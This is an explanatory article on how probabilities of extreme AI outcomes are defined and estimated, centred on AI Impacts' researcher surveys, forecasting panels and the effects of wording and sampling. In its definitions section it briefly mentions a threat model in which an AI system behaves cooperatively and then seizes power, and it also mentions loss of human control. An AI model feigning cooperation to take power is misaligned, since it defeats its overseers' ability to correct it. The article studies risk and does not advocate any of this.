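# Extreme good and bad outcomes from advanced AI: how their probabilities are estimated and used in policy

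## What counts as an extremely good or bad outcome

Advanced artificial intelligence loosely means AI systems that could do most or all of the work people do today. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies disagree about where such systems would lead. Some fear human extinction, while others expect an end to most disease, much longer lives and economic growth far faster than rich countries are used to. Many give weight to both possibilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 64% put some probability on both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

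Forecasters call extremely good or bad results "tail outcomes", after the thin ends of a probability curve, and usually give each a low probability. The best-known estimate of this kind is p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Different people's p(doom) estimates are hard to compare because each person decides what counts as doom and what time frame to use.

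### Advanced AI and full automation

Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without human help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better than people and for less money. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it, so a country could reach both milestones while everyone still had a job.

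The respondents' combined forecasts put HLMI and full automation some 70 years apart, although the two ought to arrive at about the same time because jobs consist of tasks. The reason for the gap is unclear, so a probability that assumes HLMI can't simply be applied to a world of full automation.

Other writers use looser terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can automate most human tasks, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field, perhaps even all of humanity combined. Forecasters sometimes use scenarios instead of such labels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is based on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, people with strong forecasting records and the US public.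 In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in its slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant.

### The ladder of bad outcomes

The least severe outcomes that count as extreme are on the scale of a large industrial accident. LEAP's organisers asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion. A $5 billion malfunction that killed nobody would meet the Metaculus threshold but not LEAP's.

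The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies between studies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a five-level scale of harm. In MIT FutureTech's description of the scale, 1 to 99 deaths are "substantial", 100 to a million are "severe", and more than a million are "catastrophic". The scale also covers money, rights and democracy, and the experts had to use whichever measure gave the highest level. Financial losses become catastrophic at $100 billion, so a loss of that size with no deaths is in the lowest category in LEAP and the highest in the MIT study. The University of Queensland's announcement of the results (2026) described a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A "10% chance of catastrophe" in a headline about the study would therefore include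 the chance of a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that is more than 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people out of fewer than two billion, would not have qualified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also sets its threshold for catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than killed, so far milder events can meet it. Its examples include mass unemployment and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people.

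The next category up depends on whether humanity can recover, rather than on how many people die. Grey and Segerie, drawing on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, call a risk existential when it would end humanity or permanently prevent civilization from reaching its potential. A plague that killed half the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

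Extinction is the most obvious case of existential catastrophe. The other main case is disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. Amadori and colleagues describe two ways this could happen: a single AI system could behave cooperatively for a while and then seize power, or people could gradually hand over economic, political and social functions until they can no longer take them back.

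Surveys often combine human extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answered 10% may have assigned nine of those percentage points to futures in which humans survive but lose power. A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk had the opposite problem. Its definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and civilizational collapse, so it would have excluded a future in which AI systems ran everything while the economy boomed. The organisers listed a better definition of "AI takeover" among the things to fix.

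### Severe outcomes with few deaths

Some outcomes near the top of the severity scale need not involve any deaths. A totalitarian government that no one can ever remove is existential by Grey and Segerie's definition, and the MIT scale puts "authoritarian lock-in" at its highest level. Amadori and colleagues trace one version of the fear of lock-in to what they call the dominance doctrine, the idea that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can neutralize every rival's defenses with few resources and then keep those rivals defenseless.

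LEAP's organisers turned the worry about permanent authoritarian rule into a question that people can check. They asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently puts two in that category, China and Russia. The question is sensible, but it measures something narrower than the worry behind it. Authoritarian regimes have ended before, and authoritarian rule would be existential only if it never ended, which no forecast that resolves on a fixed date can establish.

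Slower losses are even harder to define. Grey and Segerie discuss enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and value lock-in, in which today's moral views become fixed before anyone can improve on them. They also mention a loss of purpose among people who are otherwise safe and comfortable and, at the other extreme, more suffering than in all of history, possibly in artificial minds. If suffering on that scale is possible, extinction may not be the worst outcome.

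The boundary between extreme outcomes and ordinary change is also blurry. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without ending civilization. Some of them foresee people taking part in the economy only as owners and consumers. Readers might disagree about whether that would be welcome leisure or disempowerment.

### The good end

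*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is an early detailed account of the best case. Amodei assumes "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then describes what could happen in the five to ten years after such AI arrives if everything goes right.

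Amodei's central guess is that advanced AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of enabling discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which are made roughly once a year. The same few people tend to make them, and often they could have been made much sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. If a lack of talent limits discovery, adding far more talent might produce ten times as many discoveries. Amodei is open to even faster progress, perhaps 1,000 years' worth in five to ten, but is very skeptical that a century of it could fit into one year, because experiments on cells and animals can only go so fast and some discoveries depend on others.

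The essay also lists reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. The lifespan claim is the shakiest. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, but he concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, largely in childhood. A second doubling would require slowing aging itself, and his evidence for this is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

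The essay's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for long stretches of the late twentieth century. At 20%, and with a steady population, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. Amodei says the region would reach China's present level in five to ten years. Growth of 20% would roughly achieve that in ten years, but after five years output per person would be only about $5,000.

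Amodei gives no probabilities for these predictions. He calls them guesses, says his list of medical advances rests on no rigorous method, and worries that an AI executive who talks about benefits will sound like a propagandist. He is much less sure about politics than about medicine, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace. A world could have both his cures and a permanent dictatorship, which makes it awkward to treat good and bad outcomes as opposite ends of one scale. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it reflects his worry that governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate them.

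More recent work describes good outcomes in measurable terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) covers yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (about 2.5 million in 2023), US life expectancy (now 79) and economic growth. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, a rate that doubles output every 35 years. At 10% a year, output would double about every seven years. The panel also forecast average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 and expected it to stay nearly flat even if AI advances rapidly, so health and wealth may be poor measures of flourishing.

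Older survey questions define outcomes much less precisely. Grace and colleagues asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ranging from "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" to "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)". Progress towards extinction can be measured in deaths, so forecasters can set checkable thresholds, such as the death of 10% or 95% of the population. Flourishing has no unit of measurement, and the question sets no rate for "rapid" growth, so the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled, might well qualify as extremely good.

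The same survey also asked follow-up questions about extinction and disempowerment. The answers were close to those for "extremely bad", which suggests that respondents had outcomes that severe in mind. The published results contain no matching check on "extremely good". In 2023 the median respondent gave 10% to the best category and 5% to the worst. Many respondents may have been picturing only a very good century for the best category, so these figures don't show that an outcome as good as extinction is bad is twice as likely as extinction.

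### What a stated probability means

Even when people estimate the chance of the same outcome, a single percentage can mislead because the median and mean can differ. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by five, is 15%, mostly because of one person's answer. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. Low answers can also bring the mean below the median, as they did on the Metaculus question about AI malfunctions, where the median was 75% and the mean was 64%.

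A conditional probability assumes that another event has happened. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters settled on a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95% or more. The overall chance of near-extinction from AI catastrophe also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who accepted the 45% and thought an AI catastrophe 4% likely would put that overall chance at 0.04 × 0.45, or 1.8%.

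The time horizon is the period a forecast covers. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These estimates differ only because they cover periods of different lengths.

"10% by 2100", "10% if HLMI is built" and "10% within a decade" are three different claims. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 10% in every decade until one happened, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 54%. A 10% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century is only about 1.4% per decade. The HLMI claim depends on how likely HLMI is ever to be built. Someone who puts that at 60% gets a 6% risk from HLMI, plus any risk from weaker systems. This claim also has no deadline, because the survey question was about the long run, so it would include a catastrophe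 in 2300.

Forecasts can change greatly with the outcomes and period a question covers. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project with only 22 participants, the worried half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical half at 0.12%. The organisers then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The worried group answered 40% and the skeptics 30%. Part of the convergence came from timing, because the worried group placed most of its risk before 2100 while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. But the second question changed both the outcomes and the time horizon, so those figures alone cannot separate the two effects.

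## Large surveys of AI researchers

Many of the best-known estimates for extreme good and bad outcomes come from polls of AI researchers. Such polls date back to at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

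The main modern series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and Grace and colleagues published it in a journal in October 2025, two years after collecting the answers.

### How AI Impacts ran its surveys

The questions have hardly changed since 2016, so the answers can be compared over time, though the pool of people surveyed has changed more. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people (17%) responded. For 2023, the group added three more conferences and a journal, and invited every author it could reach. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of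 them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

The organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering 5% of the 2023 list $50, or a charitable donation of the same size, and offering another 5% nothing. The group offered money or a donation responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They also kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks.

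Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so some published results come from a few hundred people. But everyone who got far enough in the survey saw the question about long-run outcomes, and 2,704 people answered it in 2023.

### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. Respondents could put probability on three outcomes between the two extremes: on balance good, more or less neutral, and on balance bad.

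The median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% in all three surveys.

Five separate medians don't describe any one person's view. In 2023 the medians among academics, from the best outcome to the worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%.

The share of very worried researchers can also change a lot while the median stays the same. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) compares the full range of answers in 2016 and 2022. The share of researchers who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50% likely rose from 3% to 9%, while the median did not change. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

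Average pessimism fell in the year after ChatGPT's launch, which is surprising because two prominent open letters warned of the dangers of AI during that time. The 2023 survey invited a wider pool of researchers, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as everyone else. A change in who finished the survey is harder to rule out. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% in 2022. If the people who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 mean was too high and pessimism fell less than the averages suggest.

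A small group of respondents was also very confident that the outcome would be extremely good. In 2022 the mean probability for "extremely good" was 24%, more than twice the median. The other means were 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad.

Many respondents were both hopeful and fearful. The 64% who gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes include people who gave one of them just 1%, so a 5% threshold is more informative. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think extremely bad outcomes are.

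The median researcher also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Both medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Other answers seem to conflict with the extinction figures. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. A researcher could hold all these views if they thought the public worried about the wrong things, but the survey had no question about which concerns respondents had in mind.

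### Faster or slower

In 2023 AI Impacts added a question asking what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual worry that a cautious laboratory or country would fall behind its rivals.

Of those who chose one of the options, 5% wanted much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current (2023) speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), and about 80% chose the current speed or one step either side of it. A majority sees at least a 5% chance of disaster, but most did not want slower progress, perhaps because many of the same people also expect large benefits. Most of those who did want slower progress expressed only a mild preference,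 choosing "somewhat slower".

Wording seems to matter here too. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). "As quickly as possible" is an extreme position that a researcher content with the current pace could easily reject, so the two surveys may have found the same mix of opinion.

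A newer, small poll suggests some movement towards caution. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently citing the same poll. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is nearly ten percentage points in either direction, so the difference from the 35% in 2023 could be chance.

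### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results appear not to be public. Grace's *FAQ* lists them as "coming soon". When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results should be out soon.

A chart that circulated in September 2026 could easily be mistaken for a large survey of AI researchers, but its origin is unclear. The writer Hanania presented it as a survey from December 2024, with a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, and a quarter were at or above 25%. AI Impacts published a report that month, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), but it covers the timing of AI milestones. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress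 in AI*, which announced the report, describes it as a new analysis of answers from 2023. Even if the chart does show researchers' views in 2024, its 10% median wouldn't prove that concern had doubled, because one of AI Impacts' questions about extinction already had a median of 10% in 2023.

### What other surveys found

Müller and Bostrom put an early version of the five-outcome question to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less demandingly than later surveys did, as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. On average, they gave a probability of 24% to "extremely good" and 18% to "extremely bad", which the survey also labelled "existential catastrophe".

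In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before. They wrote to 2,652 people, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probabilities respondents gave for outcomes from advanced AI were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad.

| Survey | Respondents | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
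|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | mean 24% | mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | median 20% | median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | median 20% | median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | median 10%, mean 24% | median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | median 10% | median 5%, mean 9% |

The 2019 survey drew respondents from the same two conferences as the AI Impacts surveys before and after it, but its median for the worst outcome was less than half of theirs. The steady 5% in the AI Impacts surveys may therefore partly reflect how they are run. The 2019 figure for the best outcome matches that of 2016, which suggests that optimism fell between 2019 and 2022.

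Several surveys did not ask for probabilities. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, from a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed. In 2023 the polling company The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic, though only 2% were extremely pessimistic. Neither result can be converted directly into a percentage risk. A professor who is "somewhat optimistic" could still think extinction 5% likely, as about half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey did.

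The survey that most directly challenges AI Impacts has the same problem. A University College London team asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, and concludes in the subtitle that the survey "suggests not". The most common worry was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). According to Tech Brew, 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw the reverse.

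Karanam's figures show what researchers think about first, not how likely they think extinction is. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. The two surveys agree fairly well on everyday concerns. When AI Impacts presented eleven worrying scenarios in 2023, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Karanam's 3% also leaves out answers about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%), which would bring the total to as much as 10%.

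Playtech reports that 9.7% of respondents to the Cybernews poll expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5% expected a good one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents (10 of 103) who expected the worst outcome, though it is easily mistaken for the probability of that outcome. The nearest equivalent in the AI Impacts series is the 9% of researchers in 2022 who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50% likely.

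### Who gets asked

Müller and Bostrom's overall mean of 18% for existential catastrophe combines responses from four groups. Participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence gave it 24%, and those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18%. Members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6%, and respondents from a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field gave it 8%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and these people were much more likely to reply, supplying 115 of the 170 responses. If each group had counted equally, the mean would have been 14%. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors together averaged about 7%, which is close to the 9% that AI Impacts found a decade later among authors at technical conferences.

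The general AI enthusiasts gave more probability to bad outcomes than the most cited authors did, but they also gave more to "extremely good" ones (28%, compared with 20%). People who expect AI to transform everything seem to put more weight on both extremes, and less on the middle, than people who expect less of it.

People who work on the danger professionally gave far higher estimates. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine put it at 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median AI researchers gave for "extremely bad" in 2023, even though the researchers' question had no deadline.

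Few people would choose a career in preventing AI catastrophe if they thought the risk was one in a thousand, so a high median in this group is no surprise. The organisers made the same point. The group's estimates may still be better informed, since its members have presumably spent more time on the question than the average conference author. Either selection or expertise could explain the high median, so the result doesn't show which is responsible. Within the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. This difference could arise because studying the question makes people more worried or because worried people are more likely to study it.

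The summit's respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be bad. Another would not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the world, even if humans of today's kind no longer existed.

Answers to a poll can be too divided for an average to be meaningful. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance between 60%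 and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for catastrophe very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to give a number.

Researchers who think such questions are unanswerable tend to be missing from published medians because they don't give a number. AI Impacts, perhaps unintentionally, apparently used software that required an answer to the five-outcome question before people could continue, so these researchers had to make up an answer or quit. This produced a 100% response rate among those who saw the question, but probably also some answers that the respondents don't believe.

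### The people who didn't reply

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, so its results could be misleading if the other 85% hold different views. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more eager to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guesses that the survey attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

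In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. The median is therefore sensitive to even modest non-response bias. The broader finding, that a large share of researchers take the risk seriously, would hold unless non-respondents had very different views.

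Grace's *FAQ* gives several reasons to think they don't. A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but led the team to expect only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%. People whose main interest is AI safety may well be more eager to take part, but only 10% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought.

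Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have thought so little about a topic are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of it. This largely rules out the idea that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure.

Survey results can miss people who decline to take part because they find such questions silly or harmful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to about 49%.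 This worst case is unlikely. These people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons.

Grace's 2024 invitation also included a link where people could explain why they were declining, and 12 did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A dozen volunteers can't support a firm estimate, but Grace thinks such objectors might, at the very most, make up about a tenth of all non-respondents. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, about 53% of researchers would still give 5% or more.

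Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Respondents were 61% as likely as non-respondents to work in industry and 66% as likely to be women. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, so Mitchell's guess about junior people was partly right.

None of these imbalances seems large enough to explain the 5% median. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were underrepresented and gave a higher median for extinction or severe disempowerment (10%), so including more of them would have raised the estimate. More experienced researchers may be less pessimistic. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave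 extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of the whole sample.

### Who paid, and who chose the questions

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly focuses on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its influence over the field's priorities.

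Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back to satisfy a donor. She adds that she has published a long list of counterarguments to the case that AI will drive humanity extinct.

The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data and every question, so a sceptic can check the numbers. This is a convincing defence against the charge of rigging the answers. A funder's outlook is more likely to affect which questions get asked, and the better criticisms in Scientific American are about the questions. Dietterich objects that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and says that almost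 any answer on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Dietterich is right that a 5% risk "if HLMI exists" is not a 5% risk overall. But AI Impacts' separate questions about extinction don't include that condition, and their medians were just as high. Van Erven's complaint that the questions give no mechanism is harder to answer. Without one, respondents can't judge whether each step towards extinction is plausible, and nobody can tell whether two people who both say 5% are thinking of the same event.

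The choice of conferences also reflects a view about who counts as an expert. Mitchell points out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors study discrimination, privacy and other present harms. Including them could well have changed the results, given how much Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed.

### Knowing AI and knowing the future

Dietterich doubts that most respondents do anything like a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees. She calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they should prompt dedicated study of the risks before anyone acts on the exact figures. The journal article also notes that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists often predict poorly even within their own subjects.

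If only a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, then safety campaigners can't have dominated the sample, which supports Grace's position on bias. But it also counts against her, because it means most of the "expert" estimates came from people with no special expertise in the question.

Grace gives two reasons for collecting the estimates anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. This holds even if every individual estimate is poor, because it requires only that a large group of researchers decline to rule extinction out. The second is that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to speed up or restrain a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know how it works. This reason holds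 only if the estimates carry some information about what will happen. The answers are so far apart that most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other fields, but they leave open whether that is true for AI.

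## How wording and averaging change the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The versions differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
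|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People were assigned to the versions at random, so the three groups should have held similar views. Any difference in their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the wording.

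### A part that seems likelier than the whole

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Someone might also use an obedient system to design a pathogen, or governments might fight a war with AI weapons. The probability of extinction from AI advances of any kind must therefore be at least as high as the probability of extinction through loss of control. But the researchers' median estimate was 5% for AI advances of any kind and 10% for loss of control. Nobody saw both versions of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers are inconsistent with each other.

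The doubling of the median exaggerates the problem. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Here the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median to 10%. The mean rose by about a fifth, which is still more than chance would normally produce. The difference also appeared in the 2022 survey, which had the same two medians and a similar gap between its means (15.7% and 20.5%).

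One likely cause is the conjunction fallacy: people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general claim that includes it, because the story is easier to picture. The phrase "inability to control" gives respondents a route to extinction, whereas they have to think of their own when asked about "future AI advances." Another possible cause is ambiguity. Some respondents may have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only how likely it would be to end in extinction, which could correctly be higher than the overall probability of extinction from AI. The survey can't separate these explanations.

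Adding a deadline of 100 years to the question made little difference. The median answer stayed at 5%, and the fall in the mean was small enough to be due to chance. Either researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

A larger discrepancy appears with the five-outcome question, where the same researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%. They gave means of 14% to 19% for extinction or permanent disempowerment alone, even though the "extremely bad" category should include both and the five-outcome question assumed that HLMI would exist, which should raise the risk. Perhaps people who are unsure lean towards an even split between the options, which is 20% each for five outcomes but 50% for a single event that either happens or doesn't.

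### Tasks, jobs and dates

Forecasts of when AI will match human workers depend even more on wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap between the two dates has been more than 60 years in every round since 2016.

Grace and colleagues point out that the two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the other question first had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably choose a later date for all jobs.

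The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but full automation only a 10% chance within 50 years.

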